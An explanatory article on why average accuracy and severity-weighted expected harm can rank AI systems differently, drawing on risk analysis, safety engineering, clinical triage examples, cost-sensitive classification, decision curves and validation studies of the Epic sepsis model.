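# Average accuracy and severity-weighted hazard in judging the safety of AI systems

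## What do accuracy, reliability and safety each measure?

Average accuracy and severity-weighted hazard are two ways of judging an AI system by its mistakes. Average accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right, counting every case equally. Severity-weighted hazard, or expected harm, is how often each kind of mistake happens in use, weighted by how bad it is. The two measures can rank systems differently, because one system may make a few grave mistakes and another many trivial ones. Developers tend to publish average accuracy, such as a diagnostic program's score on a set of test images, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the program wants something closer to severity-weighted hazard. Engineers working on missiles and chemical plants dealt with the same difference long before machine learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

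### Accuracy, error rate, pass rate and uptime

A program that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a program checks chest X-rays from 1,000 patients for pneumonia, and 100 of them have it.

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program says yes | 80 true positives | 50 false positives |
| Program says no | 20 false negatives | 850 true negatives |

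Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells divided by the total, which is (80 + 850) / 1,000, or 93%. The error rate is the remaining 7%. The formula counts false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses) equally. A second program with 50 misses and 20 false alarms also scores 93%, though it misses pneumonia in 30 more people.

Pass rate is the same idea applied to tasks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with checkable results, and the pass rate is the share that a system completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe this average as the dominant way of evaluating AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a database or a web browser. They object that it counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of someone's files. It also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks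 each time. Two agents could both pass 80% of the time, one by solving the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every attempt and the other by solving any given task on four attempts out of five. An owner can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second could fail on any of them. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, which is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

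Uptime is the share of time a service is running and responding. An uptime of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of outage a year. A chatbot can have perfect uptime while giving the wrong dose to everyone who asks, because uptime doesn't measure the quality of the responses.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is damage. NIST, the US standards agency, adopts a definition of safety in its AI Risk Management Framework that covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, and many safety standards sort it into named categories. A hazard is a condition or a behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. Exposure is how often people or property are in a position to be harmed, and it can vary widely from place to place. Nancy Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, gives the example of bird strikes, which are far more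 likely to bring down an aircraft at Midway Island than at most other places, so a worldwide average would understate the risk there.

Risk brings these together with probability. The definition that analysts still cite is by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
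3. If it does happen, how bad is it?

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" uses an ocean crossing to distinguish risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a large liner. The difference comes from safeguards, which can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, so a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. Likewise, an AI system's mistakes are less dangerous when somebody is looking out for them.

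Each set of answers to the three questions gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the full list of these, a "set of triplets" *R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}. Here is such a list for an imaginary household robot over a year, assuming at most one of the scenarios happens.

| Scenario | Probability | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
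|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches a door | 0.1 | $50 | 0.111 |
| Breaks a window | 0.01 | $500 | 0.011 |
| Battery starts a fire | 0.001 | $50,000 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotted against damage, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

Kaplan and Garrick call the common definition of risk as probability times consequence misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Multiplying probability by damage for each of the robot's three lines and adding the results gives an expected damage of $60 a year, $50 of it from the fire. A second robot that is certain to do $60 of damage to the skirting boards every year has the same expected damage. The difference between the robots should matter a good deal to a single uninsured household, though it might not matter to an insurer with a hundred thousand such households. Kaplan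 and Garrick conclude that the risk is the curve, not its mean. They add that one curve is not enough, because the analyst is also unsure where it lies.

Kaplan and Garrick's objection also applies to severity-weighted hazard, which is a mean, although unlike accuracy it is a mean of damage. The name is also slightly inaccurate in their vocabulary, because a hazard has no probability attached to it, and a figure that includes how often things happen measures risk. Usage varies elsewhere too. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that risk can mean simply the probability that a system fails within a given time. Rabanser and colleagues credit Kaplan and Garrick with treating risk as the product of probability and severity, a reading Kaplan and Garrick warned against. However, Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety score out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in would hide rare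 catastrophes.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they define as a degree of belief about what will happen. Accuracy on a test set is a frequency, while the *p* in a triplet is a probability that concerns patients or roads new to the system. The test score is evidence about *p* only to the extent that the test cases resemble those the system handles in use.

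### Why reliable and safe are different properties

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A failure is a case where it does not. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Because reliability is measured only against the specified requirements, an accident can happen even when every part is reliable. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

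An electric car window can be reliable and still be dangerous because of a bad specification. Suppose the window has closed with full force all ten thousand times someone pressed the switch. It is highly reliable, but if its specification didn't account for children's fingers, it is also dangerous, and a better motor will not fix that.

Leveson's white paper describes a similar industrial case at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The plant's engineers had told the programmers that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the cooling water was only starting to increase, so the water stayed at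 a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere. No component had failed, and the software would have passed a test against its requirements. Leveson's remedy is to require the water valve to open before the catalyst valve, as the engineers would have done had they foreseen the sequence. This change would not make the software any more reliable.

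A system can also be unreliable but safe. A microwave oven with a worn door switch that keeps cutting the power halfway through is unreliable, but the worst it does is leave food cold. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its failures leave it in a harmless state like this. People can be unreliable and safe too. Leveson mentions operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and cites the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as a case where following the training contributed to the loss.

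A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, uses invented numbers to contrast reliability with safety. One program meets its specification 99% of the time but kills 0.2 people per run on average, which is twenty people per failure if all the deaths come from failures. Another program meets its specification only 80% of the time but never hurts anyone.

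Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Nobody in this literature seems to dispute that it is insufficient, but whether it is necessary is less settled. Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, a set of course notes based on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, describes reliability as essential for safety, though not enough by itself. Much of the disagreement goes away once one considers whether the system has a harmless state to fall back on. A microwave and a nuclear reactor can both be stopped. Leveson notes in her white paper that nuclear plants rely on shutdown as a main safety measure, whereas an aircraft in flight does not always have that option. Where stopping is dangerous, some function has to keep working, so the course notes seem right that reliability is essential in those cases.

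Reliability and safety can conflict. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. An engineer who counted only bursts would record the stronger tank as an improvement.

Safety also depends on things outside the component. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. She argues that software likewise only sends signals, and whether they hurt anyone depends on the machinery and people they reach. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this to AI in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, arguing that attention has drifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI" and should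 shift back.

Accuracy is much closer to reliability than to safety. When an AI system is tested, the answer key serves as the specification, and accuracy measures how often the output matches it. But accuracy is a limited measure of reliability, because the engineering definition includes a period of time and a set of operating conditions, and a score from a single benchmark run includes neither. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They use the word more broadly than Leveson does, and count safety, in the narrow sense of limited damage when something goes wrong, as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. Anyone reading both literatures has to check which sense an author means.

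Leveson disagrees with the risk analysts about probability estimates. Kaplan and Garrick think a careful analyst can estimate probabilities even for rare events, and they account for overlooked scenarios by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability too. Leveson, in her column, wants engineers to stop basing confidence on such estimates. She says she has examined hundreds of accident reports, and that in virtually every case a probabilistic assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. This is a serious warning, but her sample leaves out systems that had equally reassuring assessments and no accidents, so it can't be used to determine how often the assessments are wrong. Her other reason seems stronger: most of these assessments cover only random hardware failures, so they omit flawed requirements and human decisions.

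### Why averages make the headlines

Developers lead with accuracy and pass rates mostly for practical reasons. Averages take less work to produce than estimates of harm. Once a test has an answer key, a script can mark thousands of answers, whereas estimating harm requires someone to work out what each kind of mistake would lead to, who would suffer it and whether anyone would notice in time. Averages are also easier to compare, because two companies can run the same questions. Estimates of harm depend on the hospitals or roads where a system is used, so an estimate for one company's customers may not apply to another's.

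Rabanser and colleagues criticise average success but grant that it is a clean target for optimisation. An engineer can change the system, run the test again and see whether the number went up. NIST's framework recommends that measurements of accuracy and reliability take into account that some failures do more harm than others. Following that advice requires deciding how much worse one mistake is than another, a decision people can put off by using a plain average.

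## How can a more accurate system be more dangerous?

Expected harm can show that a system with fewer mistakes than its rival is the more dangerous of the two. To calculate it, start with one kind of error in one kind of situation. The number of times the error happens is the number of uses, times the share of uses in which the situation comes up, times the chance of the error there. Multiplying by a severity weight, which states how much one such error counts relative to others, gives the harm from that error. The total is the sum over all situations and errors:

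*H* = *N* × Σ (*q*ₛ × *p*ₛₑ × *w*ₑ)

Here *N* is the number of uses, *q*ₛ is the share of uses in situation *s*, *p*ₛₑ is the chance of error *e* in that situation, and *w*ₑ is the error's severity weight. The weights don't have to be in money. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

If every error has a weight of 1, *H* is the number of errors, and accuracy is 1 − *H*/*N*. So accuracy is a special case of expected harm in which all mistakes are treated as equally bad.

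### Two triage systems

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs for triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. It tests both on the same 10,000 queries, of which 500 are emergencies. A false alarm sends someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, and a missed emergency delays care for a patient in danger. Let a missed emergency count as much as 50 false alarms.

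| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (out of 9,500) | 450 | 100 |
| Missed emergencies (out of 500) | 50 | 200 |
| Total errors | 500 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| Expected harm | 2,950 | 10,100 |

System A misses 10% of emergencies, which contributes 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 50 = 2,500 to its total harm. Its 450 false alarms, weighted at 1 each, bring the total to 2,950. System B misses 40% of emergencies, which contributes 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 50 = 10,000, and its 100 false alarms bring the total to 10,100. System B is therefore more than three times as harmful as System A, even though it is two percentage points more accurate.

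The weight of 50 is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With a weight of *w* for a missed emergency, A scores 450 + 50*w* and B scores 100 + 200*w*. The scores are equal when 350 = 150*w*, or *w* is about 2.3, and A is safer at any higher weight. Two doctors who disagree about whether a missed emergency is 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm should both choose A. For comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights severe harms 24 times as heavily as mild ones.

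False alarms also do some harm. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that they divert staff and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse patient outcomes. A missed emergency does not always cause harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which the tool rated 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, yet a review of 21 critical assessments found no threat to patient safety. Any single weight for missed emergencies therefore averages over some very harmful misses and some harmless ones.

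A useless program that tells every patient there is no emergency is 95% accurate, the same as System A, but its expected harm is 25,000. Another useless program, which sends everyone to the emergency department, is 5% accurate, but its expected harm is 9,500, still lower than System B's. The first program can arise by accident. Elkan observes that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, and that when all but one class is rare, C4.5, a program for building decision trees, often produces a tree that puts every case in the common class.

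The break-even weight also depends on how common emergencies are. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that when there are two kinds of error, the choice that minimises expected loss depends only on the ratio of two products, one for each type of case. Each product is that type's share of cases multiplied by the weight given to getting them wrong. Making emergencies rarer therefore has the same effect as making each one matter less. If each system kept its error rates but only 1% of queries were emergencies, the break-even weight would rise to about 12. If half of queries were emergencies, B would also be the less accurate system, at 79% against 93%.

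A published accuracy score depends on the mix of cases tested. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89%, but half of its test cases needed immediate emergency care, and the study cautions readers to take that mix into account. The same models could have a very different accuracy at a telephone service where few callers have emergencies.

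When ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, was given more clinical information in a test, it became more accurate overall but underestimated the urgency of more emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote each test case in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The added findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from patients who could have stayed at home, for whom excessive urgency fell from 95.3% of responses to 34.4%. Among emergencies, the share of responses that advised too little urgency rose from 46.9% to 56.2%.

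That last increase amounts to three extra responses out of 32, all from two medical conditions, and could easily be chance (*P* = 0.62). It does not show that laboratory results make the tool more dangerous. But accuracy rose by 23 points with no sign of a drop in missed emergencies, which can be fatal.

### When accuracy is a fair guide

Accuracy is a good guide to safety when the possible errors are about equally severe. If the worst error is at most *r* times as bad as the mildest, a system that makes more than *r* times as many errors as another must do more harm, whatever mix of errors each makes. System A makes 1.67 times as many errors as System B, so we could be certain that B is safer only if a missed emergency were less than 1.67 times as bad as a false alarm.

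Modest severity weights may also change little because the grave errors are spread out. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave questions about construction rules a weight of 3 if they concerned threats to life, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. Over 97 runs, the weights changed the error rate by about 4% of its value, out of a possible 17% or so. Plain accuracy was a reasonable substitute for the weighted measure there, though weights that only go up to 3 could not have changed the result much.

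A system that makes fewer errors of every kind is safer under any set of severity weights, so evaluators don't have to agree on the weights. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, and its results came close to this case.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
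| Exactly the right urgency | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Too little urgency | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Too much urgency | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The most accurate model also did best on both kinds of error. The differences in excessive urgency were small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no trade-off like the one between Systems A and B.

Accuracy also tracks harm when all types of error fall by the same proportion. If a developer halves every error rate, expected harm halves as well. Something like this may have happened in image recognition. *When does dough become a bagel* (2022) compared the mistakes of an older model and a more accurate one on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found no significant difference in severity. That result does not establish that the mix of errors stayed the same. However, even when all error rates fall proportionally,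 accuracy only tracks changes in one system's harm over time, not differences between systems. If System B's error rates were all halved, System B would be 98.5% accurate with an expected harm of 5,050, and it would still be more harmful than System A at 95%.

Outside these conditions, the two measures can rank systems quite differently. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested voice systems on calls where the speaker's voice should affect the decision, and gave threats to life a weight of 10 and minor service problems a weight of 1. The rankings of 32 systems and baselines by accuracy and by weighted risk had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Accuracy was still informative, because one of the three systems with the lowest risk was only 9% accurate and scored well largely by asking for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed caution. Changing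 the weights barely affected the risk ranking, but penalizing systems for delaying a decision or doing nothing affected it a lot. An expected-harm figure that leaves out errors of omission favors systems that delay or do nothing, even when they are useless.

Accuracy can rank systems correctly and still be a poor guide to how much work to give them. *Adapt or Calibrate* (2026) examined programs that answer questions about medical images, and calculated the largest share of the work each method could take on while keeping the error rate below a limit. Weighting the more consequential questions up to nine times as heavily left the ranking of methods almost unchanged, but on one dataset it roughly halved the share of the work they could take on with a 20% limit.

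### Upgrades and growth in use

Suppose System B's developer releases an upgrade that removes all 100 false alarms but none of the missed emergencies. Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, while expected harm falls only from 10,100 to 10,000. If false alarms had a weight of zero, expected harm would not change. An upgrade that instead removed 100 missed emergencies would also raise accuracy to 98%, but it would cut expected harm to 5,100. Readers of a release note that reported only accuracy could not tell the two upgrades apart.

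Upgrades can also introduce new mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which a more accurate update lowered the performance of people working with the program, because they had to relearn where it made mistakes.

Reporting the average severity of mistakes alongside accuracy can still mislead, because extra mild mistakes lower the average while adding to total harm. System B's average severity is 10,100 / 300, or about 34. If it also made 700 extra false alarms, the average would fall to 10,800 / 1,000, or about 11. The same problem arose in image recognition. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) proposed two training methods meant to make a program's errors milder, such as confusing two similar species rather than two unrelated ones. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) later found that the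 methods had lowered the average largely by adding mild mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem in their safety score for AI agents by multiplying the average severity of violations by the probability of a violation.

The formula also includes *N*, the number of uses, which accuracy does not measure. If System A went from 10,000 queries to a million with the same error rates, it would still be 95% accurate, but it would miss 5,000 emergencies instead of 50. If a developer halved every error rate while use quadrupled, the system would be more accurate, but total harm would double. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that developers now deploy language models to hundreds of millions of users. If 300 million people each asked one question a day, a failure that occurred once in ten million answers would happen about 30 times a day.

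A system can cause more total harm without increasing harm in the world, because its new users may have moved from something worse, such as guessing. Harm per use is the better figure for choosing between systems, while a health service planning for the injuries it will have to treat is better served by total harm.

### The mean, the worst case and the worst few per cent

Expected harm is a mean, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to means applies to it. The three imaginary triage services below have the same expected harm, measured over 100 weeks in the same units as before.

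| | Service C | Service D | Service E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 100 weeks at 10 | 95 weeks at 5 | 99 weeks at 8 |
| Bad weeks | none | 5 weeks at 105 | 1 week at 208 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst week | 10 | 105 | 208 |
| Average of the worst five weeks | 10 | 105 | 48 |

The triage services differ in their worst weeks, but comparing them this way ignores how often bad weeks happen, and the result depends on how long someone observes them. The worst possible outcome is the same for every service, since any of them might one day miss a fatal emergency.

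The last row is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe a simple method from finance, which is to average the worst few per cent of outcomes. They call the result expected shortfall, but work on AI now commonly calls it conditional value at risk (CVaR), the name used in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. With 100 weeks and a level of 5%, it is the average of the worst five weeks. By this measure Service D is the most dangerous, although Service E had the worst single week.

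CVaR differs from value at risk, a measure banks have long used. Value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst 5%, here the score of the fifth-worst week. That score is 8 for Service E and 10 for Service C, so E looks safer. E's week at 208 has no effect on the result. Acerbi and Tasche object that value at risk does not measure how large the losses are beyond the cut-off.

Ties need some care when the data are few. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages exactly the worst 5% of outcomes, which gives 48 for Service E. Averaging every week at least as bad as the fifth-worst would instead include all 100 weeks, because the 99 ordinary weeks are tied with the fifth-worst, and would give the mean, 10.

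Whether this matters in practice depends largely on whether errors happen together. If each missed emergency comes from something unusual about one patient, good and bad luck mostly cancel out over thousands of queries, and the mean is a good guide. But a faulty update can affect every patient in the same week. Acerbi and Tasche point out that the risks of separate parts add up in full only when those parts can go wrong at the same time. Ten hospitals that use different programs have some protection from this, much more than if they all shared one program.

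*SHARP* (2026) found that language models with similar average risk can also differ clearly in their worst results. It scored models on a combined measure of social harm, covering areas such as bias and ethics, and averaged the worst 5% of each model's results. The highest of these averages, for Meta's LLaMA-3 405B, was more than four times the lowest. *SHARP* also cautions that a model may score low because it refuses to answer, much as a voice system can lower its risk by putting off decisions.

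Rabanser and colleagues go further and treat severe violations by AI agents as a hard constraint that can't be traded off against other qualities. A strict limit makes sense for an action such as deleting a company's database, which an engineer can block. It would not help the hospital choose a triage program, because both candidates miss emergencies and would fail it. CVaR can still rank them, but only on harms that appear in the data. A catastrophe that happens once in a thousand weeks has about a one in ten chance of appearing in 100 weeks of records.

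## How should a classifier be scored when its mistakes cost different amounts?

Many classifiers produce a probability, such as a 15% chance that a patient has an infection, and someone has to choose the cut-off for acting on it. The right cut-off depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and so does the choice between two classifiers.

### The cost matrix and the threshold probability

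A cost matrix assigns a cost to each combination of decision and true class. In the simplest kind, correct decisions have zero cost, a false positive has cost *f*, and a false negative has cost *m*.

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | *f* |
| Don't treat | *m* | 0 |

Elkan starts from the rule that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a patient has probability *p* of being ill. Treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *f*. Leaving the patient untreated is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *m*. Treatment costs no more than the alternative when (1 − *p*) × *f* ≤ *p* × *m*, which rearranges to:

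*p* ≥ *f* / (*f* + *m*)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, *t*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *t* is 50%, the cut-off that learning methods use implicitly when they maximise accuracy. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *t* is 10%, so it can be right to treat someone who is probably healthy. With the weight of 50 given earlier to a missed emergency, *t* is just under 2%.

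Correct decisions often have costs too, because even a patient who needs a drug suffers its side effects. The formula still works if *f* is the extra cost of treating a healthy person rather than leaving them alone, and *m* is the extra cost of leaving an ill person untreated rather than treating them. Only the ratio of *f* to *m* affects the threshold.

Cost matrices are easy to fill in wrongly. Elkan's example is the matrix supplied with a well-known set of German loan data, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal. This error doesn't change which loans to approve, because the corrected matrix gives the same threshold of 1/6, but it does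 distort the total costs. Someone who used those totals to compare two banks with different customers could get the wrong answer.

The threshold also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of patients given a 10% chance of illness are ill. Elkan points out that naive Bayes, a simple and popular method, tends to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He suggests finding the best threshold for such a classifier by testing different values on real cases.

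### Why the area under the ROC curve doesn't settle the choice

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients a classifier flags (its sensitivity) against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

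Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants that the AUC is objective, since everyone who calculates it from the same data gets the same number. However, the ROC curves of two classifiers often cross, and then each is better at some cut-offs. The one with the larger AUC may be worse at nearly every cut-off anyone would use. Hand cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every cut-off.

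When costs are uncertain, it is reasonable to average a classifier's losses over a range of cost ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand shows that the AUC is equivalent to such an average, but his main objection is that its weights depend on how the classifier's own scores are distributed. Comparing two classifiers by AUC is therefore like treating a missed fraud as more serious when one classifier misses it than when the other does. His proposed H measure applies the same weights to every classifier. By default, these weights are highest when the two errors cost the same. Hand admits this choice is partly arbitrary and tells researchers who know more about the costs to use their own weights.

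*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) replies that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best cut-off for their costs. If users instead set the cut-off at the score of a randomly picked case, the AUC tracks expected loss under weights that are the same for every classifier. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help a hospital much, because no hospital would want to set its cut-offs at random. For users who do choose the best cut-off, the paper recommends the area under the cost curve instead.

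Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that ranking measures are appropriate when staff must choose between patients for a fixed number of places, such as intensive-care beds. The AUC is a reasonable summary if the number of places varies, but it fits less well when staff can decide about each patient separately.

### Two tests on a cost curve

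Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and can choose between two yes-or-no tests. Test X finds 80 of the ill patients and raises 200 false alarms. Test Y finds 60 and raises 50 false alarms. Y is more accurate, at 91% against 78%. X has the larger AUC, at 0.79 against 0.77, if we draw each ROC curve by joining the test's single point to the two corners. Neither accuracy nor AUC accounts for what the mistakes cost at this clinic.

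If one miss is as bad as *m* false alarms, X's mistakes are equivalent to 200 + 20*m* false alarms and Y's to 50 + 40*m*. The two are equal when *m* is 7.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 11.8%. X is better below that threshold and Y above it.

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put this kind of comparison on a chart. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much ill patients matter in total compared with healthy ones:

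(share ill × cost of a miss) / (share ill × cost of a miss + share healthy × cost of a false alarm)

The vertical axis shows expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. Each yes-or-no test is a straight line that starts on the left at its false-alarm rate and ends on the right at its miss rate. X's line runs from 0.22 to 0.20 and Y's from 0.06 to 0.40, and they cross at 0.45 on the horizontal axis. A classifier with an adjustable cut-off has one line for each setting, and its cost curve follows the lowest line at each point.

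The two diagonals represent treating nobody and treating everybody, so a reader can see where using a test is worse than having none. This is easy to miss in a table of results. When Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of training methods, they found that at two of its four cost ratios, 5:1 and 10:1, none of the classifiers did better than always giving the same answer on the dataset they used.

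The horizontal axis combines costs with the base rate, so the same chart also applies to a clinic where the illness is rarer, provided the tests' error rates are the same there.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers mostly use a related method, decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced. It scores a test or model by its net benefit at a chosen threshold *t*:

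Net benefit = TP/*N* − FP/*N* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *N* patients. The last factor is the weight of a false positive relative to a miss. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correctly identified ill patient. Test X therefore scores (80 − 200/9) / 1,000, or 0.058, which is equivalent to finding 58 ill patients per thousand with no false alarms.

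| | Test X | Test Y | Treat nobody | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients treated (of 100) | 80 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms (of 900) | 200 | 50 | 0 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 91% | 90% | 10% |
| Net benefit at *t* = 10% | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit at *t* = 20% | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0 | −0.125 |

X is slightly better at a 10% threshold, although with only 100 ill patients a gap that small could easily be due to chance. At 20%, four false alarms cancel out one correctly identified patient, and Y is clearly better. Treating nobody is much more accurate than X, at 90%, but has no net benefit at any threshold.

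A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. For these two tests, treating everybody would have the highest net benefit below about 2.8%, X from there to 11.8%, Y from there to about 55%, and treating nobody above that. If a model gives probabilities, its cut-off also changes along the curve, because at each threshold *t* the analyst counts everyone whose predicted risk is at least *t* as positive.

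Net benefit equals the base rate minus the expected harm per patient, if a miss has a weight of 1 and a false alarm has a weight of *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, both weights are 1, so ranking tests by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Decision curves are popular partly because they are easy to produce. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) note in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that the curves don't need the outside data on costs and preferences that a traditional decision analysis usually requires. The analyst needs only the test results and a range of thresholds.

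### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive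 model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites these two figures as background to its own test in two emergency departments. Combined with the 7% sepsis rate, they imply that the model raised alerts in nearly a fifth of all hospitalizations, with about seven false alarms for each correct one.

On these figures, the model was just under 80% accurate, while a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate. Net benefit is a more useful comparison. By that measure, responding to alerts is better than doing nothing only if the share of alerts that are correct is higher than the hospital's threshold, the lowest risk at which it would respond. The model was therefore worth using only for a hospital with a threshold below 12%. If the threshold was below about 5% or 6%, responding to every patient would have been better still. These calculations are rough and assume that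 alerts give staff new information.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a case of sepsis, which Epic's analysis had defined using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a study author accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition, but called that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. No cost matrix can resolve a dispute like this, because the counts of misses and false alarms depend on the definition.

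Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients and which uses a clinical consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, far higher than the first version's 0.63. It also found that few alerts were correct and the alert burden was high, and recommended that hospitals check the model locally and silence some alerts.

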